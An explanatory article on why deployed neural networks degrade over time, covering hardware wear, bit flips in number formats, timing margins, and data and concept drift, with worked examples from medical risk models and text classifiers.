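# How deployed neural networks and their hardware degrade over time

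## What can degrade: the network, the chip and the surroundings

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match a body of examples. The developers then usually fix the weights, test the network and put it into service for tasks such as sorting X-ray images or helping to steer a car. Running a trained network to get an output is called inference. The results can get worse over the years even if the weights file stays identical.

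Performance drift is an unintended change in the quality of a deployed system's output. If the weights file has not changed, the cause must be in the incoming data, the hardware that does the arithmetic, or the conditions under which that hardware runs. Different groups have studied these causes, mostly separately. Chip designers dealt with transistors that slow down with age, and statisticians with data that stop resembling past data. More recently, operators of large data centres have found processors that return wrong results without raising any alarm.

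### Layers of multiplications and additions

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a fixed number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function called the activation function. In symbols, y = σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, b the bias and σ the activation function. The outputs y, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. Nearly all the computation consists of repeating one step, the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum.

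Lemieux and Overton (2026), in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, describe a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes the four binary digits of a whole number from 0 to 15 and classifies the number as Fibonacci (0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13) or not. It has two neurons in the first layer and one in the second, with ten weights and three biases in total, all simple values such as 0.5 or −2.

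When the input is the number 6, or 0110 in binary, the first neuron's total is 1, because its weights are 0, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 and its bias is −0.5. The other neuron in that layer has a total of −1, and the activation function replaces negative totals with 0. The last neuron multiplies both results by −2 and adds 1, which gives −1. Only a positive result means "yes", so the answer is "no", which is correct. The network gets all 16 cases right.

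Large networks do the same thing with matrices thousands of numbers wide, through tens to thousands of layers.

### From memory to arithmetic

Large networks mostly run on accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic. The common ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains how data moves through a TPU. The weights sit in high-bandwidth memory, fast memory attached to the processor. The chip copies a block of them into a smaller, faster memory on the processor, and from there into a grid that typically has 128 by 128 cells. Each cell multiplies a weight by an activation, adds the sum from the cell above and passes the new sum to the cell below. One such chip can do around 200 trillion of these multiply-accumulates per second.

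The weights therefore move all the time. The textbook gives the example of a model with 200 billion weights, at two bytes each, spread over 32 chips. Reading every weight from memory once takes about 10 milliseconds, and the chips must do this for each step of the model's output, roughly one word or part of a word. At that pace, they read each weight more than eight million times a day.

The effect of an error depends on where it occurs. If a stored weight is corrupted, every later output uses the wrong value until someone reloads the file. A one-time error in a multiplier corrupts a single calculation, but a defective multiplier can corrupt any calculation it performs for as long as the chip stays in service.

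### What changes while the weights stay the same

*Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020), a guide to machine learning projects that draws on practice at the carmaker Mercedes-Benz, lists several reasons why deployed models get worse. The first is that the data change, at a rate that depends on the subject. Stock market data are very volatile, for example, while the appearance of elephants will barely change in a few years. Data drift is a change in the inputs, and concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Inputs can also change suddenly. The guide gives the example of a software update that changes the unit of a signal, after which the model processes the new values as if they were still in the old unit.

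The hardware changes more slowly. Sensors become noisier or fail. As transistors wear, their threshold voltage (the voltage at which they switch on) rises and they switch more slowly. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise at about 50 millivolts over roughly ten years. Designers allow for this with a timing margin, extra time in each clock cycle so that a slower chip still finishes its work.

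Operating conditions can change much faster than a circuit ages. The supply voltage dips for nanoseconds and the temperature varies over milliseconds, while ageing slows a circuit over weeks and months (Firouzi, Kiamehr and colleagues, *Incorporating the Impacts of Workload-Dependent Runtime Variations into Timing Analysis*). Radiation can also disturb a circuit. A particle from a cosmic-ray shower does so for less than a nanosecond, but if it flips a bit in memory, that bit stays wrong until something overwrites it. Vibration can briefly break a weak electrical contact, and over years it can loosen a good one.

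*GPU Temperature Simulation-Based Testing for In-Vehicle Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) describes three cases in which driving software ran out of memory when the temperature varied, but not indoors at a steady temperature with the same models and computing resources. The temperature swings made the GPU's clock speed vary, which left its memory more fragmented.

These causes also interact. Heat and high voltage speed up ageing, and a dip in voltage affects an aged transistor more than a new one. Firouzi and colleagues simulated ten benchmark circuits and found that adding up the separate delays from voltage, heat and ageing underestimated the combined delay by 17% on average. Sarmadi and colleagues describe a more severe form of this effect, in which a chip accumulates wear at a high voltage, drops to a lower one to save power, and can then develop timing errors within hours.

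### Kinds of fault, and how often they occur

Engineers usually sort hardware faults by how long they last. A transient fault is a one-off error that leaves no lasting damage. Typically, a neutron from cosmic rays or a particle from slightly radioactive packaging releases charge inside the chip and causes a bit flip, which changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Writing the correct value again fixes the error.

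A permanent fault is a lasting defect caused by manufacturing or wear. *CHAOS* (2026), a paper on a tool for simulating faults, gives the example of a burnt-out transistor in a logic gate. Some permanent faults are not visible at first. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) describe weak chips that pass every test before deployment but begin to make errors within weeks or months.

An intermittent fault is a defect that shows only under some data, temperatures or voltages, such as a loose solder joint that corrupts data only when the board is warm. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) treats intermittent errors as one way permanent faults appear, whereas *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) keeps them as a separate class and adds that they are often early signs of a permanent fault. Intermittent faults are hard to find because a chip can pass a test in the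 workshop and fail again once it returns to its old workload.

Fault rates are usually measured in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. Intel's *Failure Rates*, a page of documentation for programmable chips, gives the example of a design with 5,000 FIT. Such a chip has one failure every 200,000 hours on average, or about every 22.8 years. The rates of independent chips add up, so a rate that hardly matters in one car can matter a great deal in a data centre. Ten of these chips together have 50,000 FIT, or one failure every 2.3 years, and ten thousand chips with only 100 FIT each would have a failure about every six weeks.

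A FIT figure assumes a steady failure rate. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* limits that assumption to a device's normal life, since the rate climbs once wear sets in. For faults caused by cosmic rays, the figure also depends on location. Intel's software assumes sea level in New York, and neutron flux roughly doubles with every 1,000 metres of altitude. An average can also hide differences between devices. Vavelidou and colleagues report that roughly one device in a thousand has defects that silently corrupt results, and a single defective chip may produce errors repeatedly while its neighbours work perfectly.

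### What one wrong bit does to a number

How much harm a bit flip does depends on how the chip stores numbers. Accelerators mostly use short floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold the exponent (the scale of the number) and the rest hold the mantissa (its digits). Short formats save memory and energy, and moving data uses more energy than arithmetic. Lemieux and Overton quote figures for one generation of chips in which fetching 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory takes about 350,000 femtojoules, while a 16-bit multiplication takes 210.

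FP16 and BF16 both have 16 bits. BF16, which Google introduced with its second TPU, keeps the wide range of the older 32-bit format but has fewer digits of precision. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines two versions of FP8, E4M3 and E5M2, and recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for the gradients used in training. Because 8 bits cover only a narrow range, software usually multiplies a block of numbers by a shared scale factor to make them fit.

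| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | 0.75 after its top exponent bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 49,152 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 2.6 × 10^38 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 192 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 49,152 |

The BF16 case is worth working through. If s is the sign bit, e the exponent field (0 to 255) and m the mantissa field (0 to 127), an ordinary BF16 number has the value

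(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128).

For 0.75, s is 0, e is 126 and m is 64, which gives 2^(−1) × 1.5. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes m to 65 and the value to about 0.754. Flipping the top exponent bit changes e to 254 and the value to 2^127 × 1.5, or about 2.6 × 10^38.

In the formula, exponent bit j, counting from 0 at the low end, contributes 2^j to the exponent. Flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. The factor is 2 for bit 0, 256 for bit 3, and about 3.4 × 10^38 for bit 7. The rule does not cover exponent fields of 0, which the format reserves for zero and extremely small numbers, or 255, which it reserves for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an invalid result. Flipping the top exponent bit therefore turns 1.0 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN, and any further arithmetic on a NaN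 yields another NaN.

Mantissa flips are milder. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single one changes a number by at most half its size. It also points out that an exponent flip from 1 to 0 only moves the value towards zero. But every BF16 number between −2 and 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit, and most weights in trained networks lie in that range, so a flip of that bit will usually be from 0 to 1, the more harmful direction.

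In the Fibonacci network, the effect of a bit flip depends on which bit flips. Suppose that a chip stores the network's weights in BF16 and that the first neuron applies a weight of 0.5 to the third binary digit. If the lowest mantissa bit of that weight flips, the weight becomes about 0.504 and all 16 answers stay correct. If the top exponent bit flips instead, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10^38. The network then wrongly rejects the Fibonacci numbers 2 and 3 but still answers correctly for the other 14 inputs.

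Real hardware faults often do more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a large fault injection campaign, in which researchers deliberately put errors into a simulation of a GPU's logic gates. Single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting bit-flip patterns, and some faults produced infinities, NaNs or zeros instead.

### Crashes and unnoticed errors

A wrong bit inside a chip may have no effect, for instance because the next step multiplies the wrong number by zero. It may crash the program or leave it hanging. Or the program may finish normally and return a wrong result with no error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. Users notice neither the harmless errors nor the silent ones, according to *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures in training. Many memories carry an error-correcting code, extra bits that let the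 hardware find and repair some wrong bits. A common type repairs any single wrong bit in a block and detects two wrong bits but cannot repair them. With three or more, it may miss the error or change a bit that was correct.

A silent error is usually more dangerous than a crash. When a program crashes, the operator knows at once and can restart it, switch to a backup or stop the machine. MLSysBook's *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, contrasts this with a car's perception system that keeps running but mistakes a truck for the sky. Nothing triggers the backup, and the car acts on the wrong answer. Slow degradation is also hard to catch, because outputs change little from day to day and measuring the decline requires the correct answers, which a system in the field rarely has when it must act. A crash can also injure people if the network controls a vehicle at speed and there is no backup, but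 engineers can at least design a response to a failure they can detect.

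## Chip wear and the timing margin, up to about 2015

Transistors wear out even though they have no moving parts. A transistor is a switch in which current flows from one end (the source) to the other (the drain) through a strip of silicon called the channel. An electrode above the channel, called the gate, turns the current on and off. A very thin insulating layer, the gate oxide, separates the gate from the channel. Processors combine n-type transistors, in which electrons carry the current, with p-type transistors, in which holes carry it. Holes are places where an electron is missing, and they behave like positive charges.

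Engineers had seen most forms of wear by the 1980s, but the form that limited a chip's life changed as transistors shrank. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022) give a rough chronology in *Bias Temperature Instability of MOSFETs*. In the 1980s manufacturers made transistors smaller but kept the supply at 5 volts, so the electric fields inside grew and fast electrons damaged the oxide. Lower voltages eased this in the 1990s, but by then the oxide was so thin that its breakdown became the main worry. After 2000 the main worry was bias temperature instability.

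### Charge trapped in the gate oxide

Bias temperature instability (BTI) sets in whenever there is a voltage on the gate, even if no current flows through the channel. It is usually worst in p-type transistors. Some silicon atoms at the boundary between the silicon and the oxide are bonded to hydrogen. Under the gate voltage, holes break these bonds, the hydrogen drifts into the oxide, and the broken bonds can hold positive charge. Other holes get trapped in defects inside the oxide. The positive charge counteracts the gate voltage, which raises the threshold voltage, the gate voltage needed to turn the transistor on.

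According to Entner's *Modeling and Simulation of Negative Bias Temperature Instability*, the Japanese researchers Miura and Matukura first reported bias temperature instability (BTI) in 1966. They saw it in a 300-nanometre-thick oxide heated to 300 °C. It had little practical importance for decades. Zhang and colleagues attribute its return partly to the nitrogen in newer, thinner oxides. Manufacturers added nitrogen to reduce leakage, but it makes BTI worse.

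Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, give a common formula for the rise in threshold voltage under a constant gate voltage:

ΔV_th = B × V_G^Γ × exp(−E_a / kT) × t^n

Here V_G is the gate voltage, T the temperature in kelvin and t the time under stress. B and Γ depend on the manufacturing process, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E_a is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the degradation depends on temperature. The exponent n is about 0.17.

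With an exponent this small, most of the shift comes early. Doubling the time under stress increases the shift by only about 12%, since 2^0.17 is about 1.12. A transistor that has shifted by 50 millivolts after ten years would have shifted by about 34 millivolts after the first year. The small exponent also means that a little extra stress shortens lifetime considerably. If a hotter chip has a 10% larger shift at every moment, it reaches any given limit in about 57% of the time.

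When the gate voltage is removed, some of the trapped charge escapes and part of the shift disappears. A transistor whose gate is on half the time therefore shifts only about 78% as much as one whose gate is always on, according to the duty-cycle factor that Babu and colleagues quote. This recovery also made BTI hard to measure, because the usual test raised the voltage to speed up the wear and then lowered it to take the reading. John Keane and Chris Kim, who built test chips at the University of Minnesota, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Transistor Aging* that most of the recovery happened within a few tens of microseconds, long before an ordinary reading was complete. Their chips compared two ring oscillators, which are loops of gates that switch back and forth at a rate set by the speed of their transistors. They stressed only one of the loops and could detect a slowdown of one part in 10,000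 in less than a microsecond.

Researchers have disagreed about the physics behind the formula. An older model attributed the slow growth to the time hydrogen takes to diffuse through the oxide. Zhang and colleagues argue that modern oxides are too thin for diffusion to take long, and Babu and colleagues add that the model cannot explain the fast recovery. In a rival model, charges enter and leave existing defects at many different speeds. The choice of model matters because manufacturers test chips for hours or days at high voltage and then extrapolate to years at normal voltage. Zhang and colleagues show that early models matched the test data well but failed to predict long-term wear at low voltage.

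### Hot carriers and oxide breakdown

Hot carrier injection occurs when current flows through a transistor and electrons speed up in the strong field near the drain. A few gain enough energy to escape the channel and lodge in the oxide or break bonds at its surface, which again raises the threshold voltage. The damage is concentrated near the drain, worse in n-type transistors and essentially permanent. It also depends on how often the transistor switches, as *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) explains, so a busy circuit wears faster than an idle one.

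The shift from hot carriers also follows a power law, but Babu and colleagues put the exponent between 0.3 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the time increases the shift by 41%. Under steady use, hot carriers therefore account for a growing share of the total wear as a chip ages.

Gate oxide breakdown starts when the electric field creates scattered defects in the insulator. At first these defects only trap charge. Once enough of them line up, they form a path that leaks current between the gate and the silicon below, and the transistor switches more slowly. The leak heats the oxide, which creates more defects and widens the path. In the last stage the insulator fails completely and the transistor no longer works as a switch. High voltage, heat and thin oxides all make breakdown happen sooner. Babu and colleagues list four formulas for the time to breakdown, each suited to a different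 kind of insulator. Keane and Kim point out that breakdown seldom goes far enough to disable a transistor, but a processor with billions of transistors is more likely to have one that fails.

### Metal that moves

The wires wear out as well. In 1966 Motorola, IBM, Texas Instruments and Fairchild independently found cracks in the aluminium strips that connected the transistors on their chips, as Rovitto recounts in *Electromigration Reliability Issue in Interconnects for Three-Dimensional Integration Technologies*. The cause was electromigration, in which electrons flowing through a wire collide with its metal atoms and push some of them along. The metal thins out upstream and forms holes that can cut the wire, and it piles up downstream, where it can touch a neighbouring wire and cause a short circuit.

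James Black, an engineer at Motorola, found a formula for the mean time to failure, here in its modern form:

MTTF = A × j^(−n) × exp(E_a / kT)

A depends on the metal and the shape of the wire, and j is the current density, the current per unit of cross-sectional area. In Black's theory n is 2, because with a larger current more electrons hit the atoms each second and each electron brings more momentum. Doubling the current density therefore cuts the expected life to a quarter.

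Black (1968), in *Metallization Failures in Integrated Circuits*, tested small groups of aluminium strips at current densities between 0.5 and 2.9 million amperes per square centimetre. The average life of a group ranged from 1.5 to 850 hours. Black could not determine the exponent of current density exactly from these data, but concluded that it was clearly more than 1 and close to 2. Babu and colleagues now give an exponent of 1 to 2 for copper and 2 to 3 for aluminium. Black also estimated that, at 100 °C, strips made of large, orderly crystals under a layer of glass would last nearly a thousand times as long as strips made of small crystals.

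Electromigration gives little warning, because the resistance of a wire can stay almost constant for a long time and then jump. A growing hole in the wire forces the current through less metal, which raises the current density there and makes the hole grow faster.

### How much faster a hot chip wears

The exponential term in both formulas comes from the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat speeds up chemical reactions. Engineers use it to compare wear at two temperatures:

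acceleration factor = exp[(E_a / k) × (1/T_cool − 1/T_hot)]

With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, this kind of wear is about eight times as fast in a chip running at 85 °C (358.15 K) as in one running at 55 °C (328.15 K). Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10^−5 electronvolts per kelvin, so E_a/k is about 8,123 K. Multiplying that by the difference between the inverse temperatures, 0.000255 K^−1, gives 2.07, and e^2.07 is about 8.

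Manufacturers use the same equation to estimate the effects of years of use from weeks of testing. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* gives an acceleration factor of 77 between 55 °C and 125 °C, so 1,000 hours of testing at 125 °C is equivalent to 77,000 hours of use at 55 °C, or nearly nine years.

The result depends heavily on the activation energy, which differs from one mechanism to another, so a single figure for a whole chip is a rough average. JEDEC's industry standard *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2016) lists mechanisms with their activation energies or acceleration factors. Black measured 0.48 electronvolts for the small-crystal aluminium and 1.2 for the best strips. With those values, going from 55 °C to 85 °C would speed up wear by a factor of 4 or 35 instead of 8.

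### From a slow transistor to a wrong bit

Trapped charge slows a circuit long before the circuit stops working. In a processor, a signal travels from one register (a small store that holds bits between clock ticks) through a chain of logic gates to the next register, which stores whatever bit is at its input at each tick. The slowest chain, called the critical path, sets the shortest possible clock period. If its gates together take longer than one clock period, the new bit has not arrived by the tick and the register stores the old one.

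A simple adder computes 7 + 1 in binary as 0111 + 0001, and the correct sum is 1000. A carry has to pass from the lowest position through the next two before the top bit can change from 0 to 1. If wear has slowed the circuit so much that the clock ticks just before that last change, the register stores 0000, and the chip continues with 0 instead of 8. Adding 4 and 1 needs no carry and still gives the right answer. Because only some additions fail, this kind of wear looks at first like an intermittent fault.

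In a simple approximation used by Sarmadi and colleagues, a transistor's switching delay is inversely proportional to its current, which is roughly proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold voltage. If wear raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.35 volts, then at a supply of 0.8 volts the difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.45 volts, and the delay grows by a factor of 0.5/0.45, or 11%. At a supply of 0.6 volts, the same wear shrinks the difference from 0.3 to 0.25 volts, and the delay grows by 20%.

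The following table combines this with the power law for BTI, assuming constant stress that leads to 50 millivolts after ten years.

| Time under stress | Rise in threshold voltage | Extra delay at 0.8 V | Extra delay at 0.6 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 11 mV | 2% | 4% |
| 1 month | 22 mV | 5% | 8% |
| 1 year | 34 mV | 7% | 13% |
| 10 years | 50 mV | 11% | 20% |

Electromigration can add to the delay by thinning the supply wires. A thinner wire has more resistance, so less of the supply voltage reaches the transistors. In this approximation, a 20-millivolt loss of supply voltage slows them as much as a 20-millivolt rise in the threshold voltage.

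### The bathtub curve and burn-in

The failure rate of a large batch of chips follows a bathtub-shaped curve over time. It is high at first, when chips with manufacturing defects fail, then low and fairly steady for years, and it rises again when wear sets in. According to Babu and colleagues, this rise begins after about 7 to 10 years of operation.

Manufacturers screen out early failures with burn-in, running new chips at high temperature and voltage so that the weak ones fail in the factory. According to *The Case for Microarchitectural Awareness of Lifetime Reliability* (Srinivasan, Adve and colleagues, 2003), burn-in removes most chips with manufacturing defects, so the life of those that ship depends almost entirely on wear.

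Burn-in does nothing against wear itself, since even a perfect chip wears out. Against that, designers use a margin.

### What the timing margin costs

In the simplest version, designers estimate how slow the critical path will be at the end of the chip's intended life and set the clock for that speed. If they expect the delay to grow by 11%, they might make the clock period 12% longer than a new chip needs. They can instead raise the supply voltage so that aged transistors still switch in time.

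Either way, the chip runs slower or uses more energy from the first day. With a 12% longer clock period, a new chip runs at 89% of the speed it could reach. Raising the supply from 0.8 to 0.85 volts would offset a 50-millivolt shift, but energy per switch grows with the square of the voltage, so each switch would use about 13% more energy. The higher voltage also speeds up wear.

The timing margin has to cover the worst case, which few chips ever encounter. Srinivasan and colleagues criticised the practice of qualifying processors for peak temperature and use, because most programs run cooler and the chip then lasts longer than it needs to. They proposed a processor that estimates its own wear from temperature, voltage and activity, and runs faster or slower to meet a target lifetime. In *Facelift*, Tiwari and Torrellas simulated a multicore processor that accounts for ageing when it assigns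 programs to cores and changes its voltage at chosen moments. In the simulation, a chip designed for seven years of service could run at a 14–15% higher clock frequency throughout.

There are also reasons to keep the timing margin generous. Charge trapping is random, so identical transistors on one chip age differently, and the margin has to cover the slowest path. Babu and colleagues note that systems in self-driving cars often run under heavier loads and at higher temperatures than ordinary electronics, which brings them closer to the worst case.

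Another approach is to measure the slowdown while the chip is in use. Some designs copy the critical path and time the copy. Others use registers called Razor flip-flops, which detect and correct late bits but lose clock cycles doing so. Commercial adoption was slow. Keane and Kim describe Foxton, a system that Intel planned for a server processor released in 2006. Foxton was meant to measure delays on the chip and adjust voltage and clock frequency to match, but undisclosed complications postponed it.

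### Chips that change their voltage

Modern processors save power by lowering their supply voltage when there is less work, then raise it again when there is more. The high voltage wears the chip and the low voltage makes it more sensitive to that wear, so timing errors can appear within hours. Sarmadi and colleagues call this short-term ageing and say it occurs in chips with features of 45 nanometres or smaller.

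The table above shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a chip spends nearly all its time at 0.8 volts and occasionally drops to 0.6, and its clock period at each voltage is 12% longer than a new chip needs. At 0.8 volts, the margin lasts the full ten years. At 0.6 volts, it is used up after about nine months, and a 3% margin would be gone within the first ten hours. A chip that always ran at 0.6 volts would last longer because it would wear more slowly.

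Some of the charge trapped at the high voltage escapes after the voltage drops, so errors are most likely just after the switch. Sarmadi and colleagues describe these errors as transient, and a test that waits a second before checking the chip could miss them. How soon such errors appear depends on the timing margin at the lowest voltage, and chips with a large margin may never show them.

Designers have had trouble calculating the right margin for such a chip. *Modeling and Predicting Transistor Aging under Workload Dependency using Machine Learning* (2022) describes the usual shortcut of assuming constant stress, and therefore the greatest possible wear. Design teams also commonly time a circuit as new and after 1, 5 and 10 years of aging, as if every part aged equally. Marc Swinnen of the design-software company Ansys told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that this is unrealistic.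 A block in constant use ages faster than one that is rarely active, he said, and signals between the two can become mistimed. Assuming constant stress is cautious about wear, but it does not protect a chip that changes voltage unless designers also check the worn transistors at the lowest voltage the chip will use.

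## Models that go out of date, from the 1980s to today

A trained model can also get worse on hardware that works perfectly. Its weights reflect examples collected up to a certain date, but patients, prices and language keep changing.

The term concept drift dates from 1986, when Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger described a learning program called STAGGER. The program saw objects of different sizes, colours and shapes and had to learn which ones belonged to a category. The category was first small red objects, then objects that were green or circular, and then objects that were medium or large. A program that had learned the first rule perfectly would get many answers wrong after the rule changed, even though the kinds of objects stayed the same.

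In 1996 Gerhard Widmer and Miroslav Kubat added the idea of a hidden context. The rules for forecasting the weather differ between summer and winter, for instance, but a program may receive only today's measurements and not the season. Their programs learned from a window of recent examples and shortened the window when they detected signs of a change. Some also stored old rules in case the earlier conditions came back.

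### Three ways the data can change

Suppose that x is the input to a model and y is the correct answer. P(x, y) is the probability of seeing that input together with that answer. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical models degrade, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) use four quantities to separate three kinds of change. P(x) is how common each kind of input is, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. P(y), the base rate, is how common each answer is overall, and P(x | y) is how common each kind of input is among cases with a given answer.

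- In data drift, P(x) changes. If P(y | x) stays the same, statisticians call this covariate shift. An example is a model trained on elderly patients that a clinic then uses for younger ones, with the same rules for diagnosis.
- In a base-rate change, or label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. During an outbreak, more patients have the disease, but sick patients look the same as before.
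- In concept drift, P(y | x) changes. New clinical guidelines, for example, can give a different diagnosis to a patient with exactly the same test results.

A model that had learned P(y | x) correctly for every possible patient would still give correct risks after pure data drift. Real models learn it well only for the kinds of patients that had plenty of examples in the training data, so they can do badly when unfamiliar kinds become common.

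The three kinds also overlap. If a disease becomes rarer, the clinic sees fewer patients with its symptoms, so P(x) changes. A given patient with those symptoms is also less likely to have the disease, so P(y | x) changes.

### An alert for an illness that becomes rarer

A medical alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 80% of the patients who have a condition and 10% of those who do not. The table shows how the results for 1,000 patients change if the condition becomes rarer while the alert's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

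| | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89% | 90% |

The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct, falls from 47% to 14%, so six out of seven alerts are now false. Overall accuracy rises slightly because the alert system classifies most healthy patients correctly and there are now more of them, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

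Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds. An alert multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The odds before the alert are 1 to 9 when 10% of patients have the condition, and 1 to 49 when 2% do. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9 (a 47% probability) and 8 to 49 (14%).

If only the base rate has changed, a model that outputs probabilities can be corrected by multiplying its predicted odds by the new prior odds divided by the old, which is 9/49 in this example. A predicted risk of 50% then becomes about 16%.

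The health system for US military veterans uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of going to hospital or dying within 90 days. The model is a logistic regression, which does the same arithmetic as a single artificial neuron. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues applied the model's original weights to 27.8 million yearly records from 7.2 million veterans. The share of patients who went to hospital or died fell from 3.8% among those scored in 2016 to 3.0% among those scored in 2020. Over the same period, the model's positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while its accuracy barely changed.

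The lower base rate explains nearly all of the fall in positive predictive value. The study counted the top tenth of veterans by score as high-risk, so the number of flagged patients stayed about the same even though fewer veterans needed hospital care. Even if the model had caught the same share of cases in both years, the lower base rate would have reduced the positive predictive value to about 14.5%.

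The decline was also sudden. Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between 2016 and 2018, and most inputs that shifted did so between 2019 and 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic changed who went to hospital and how often. False positives also affected the health system's count of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. By 2020, about 69% of the patients in that count were false positives, up from 61% in 2018.

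### How fast models age

The most quoted figure on this subject, that 91% of models degrade over time, comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), who called this AI ageing. They tested four types of model, including a neural network, on each of 32 datasets, which covered delays at 15 airports, prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel.

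For each of the 128 combinations, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from a later date. They then divided the later error by the error at the time of training:

relative error = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ the date of training and dT the model's age. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. They observed degradation in 91% of the combinations. In some, the error grew slowly, while in others it stayed low for a year and then rose steeply. Sometimes the typical error barely changed while the worst errors became much larger. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after about a year, but a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout.

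The 91% figure is not an estimate of how many deployed models will become useless. Vela and colleagues do not state how large a rise in error counts as degradation. The 32 datasets come from only four fields, and 26 of them cover airports or stocks, so many of the datasets are similar to each other. Every task was to predict a number from a table of data, so the results may not carry over to models that read X-rays or text.

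Vela and colleagues also argue that ageing is separate from data drift, because some models stayed accurate while their data drifted and others failed when the data looked steady. But the average error of a frozen model depends only on the model and on P(x, y), so a permanent rise in error means that P(x, y) has changed, even if the change is too subtle to see on a graph. Their experiments do show that the choice of model strongly affects how much a given change raises the error.

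In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues measured decay on eight text tasks. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 (trained it further on examples of a task) with data from one period and tested it on data from another. They kept the test set fixed and varied the age of the training data, so that a harder test set would not be mistaken for a worse model.

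Their temporal degradation score gives the average loss per time step between training and test data. Let S(t′→t) be the score of a model trained on data from time t′ and tested on data from time t. They compute

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(t′ − t)

for every training period and fit a straight line through the results. The sign factor makes D negative for models trained too early and positive for models trained too late, so the slope of the line is the speed of decay. They average this slope over the test periods.

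Performance decayed fastest on the task of guessing a US politician's party from a tweet. It was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found, on a scale up to 100. On tweets from 2020, a model trained on tweets from 2015 scored 48.4 and one trained on tweets from 2020 scored 78.0, a gap of 29.6 points, or about 5.9 a year. On tweets from 2015, the model trained on 2020 tweets scored 45.6 points lower than the one trained on 2015 tweets, or about 9.1 a year. The published decay score, which also uses the years in between, is 7.72. Part of the change was in the share of tweets from each party, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020.

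At the other extreme, the score for guessing the star rating of a Yelp restaurant review was only 0.26, as people still describe a bad meal in much the same way. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast in larger language models. The models became gradually worse at predicting the text of BBC news articles written after their release, but stayed about as good on the new Wikipedia articles in the sample, nearly all of which were about older events.

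Medical models have aged at very different speeds. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used the records of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the UK between 2012 and March 2019, of whom 2.76% died in hospital. They trained five models on the operations up to 2016, froze them and tested them on the later ones. They compared the models using a score between 0 and 1 that combined five measures of quality.

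All five models got worse. Between the first three months of 2017 and the first three months of 2019, the neural network's combined score fell by 0.027, and that of the best model, a set of decision trees built with XGBoost, fell by 0.029. Some of the drops coincided with abrupt changes in the mix of planned and emergency operations. The losses were small compared with the differences between methods. Over the whole test period, the neural network averaged 0.713, while EuroSCORE II, a risk score that heart surgeons commonly use, averaged 0.541.

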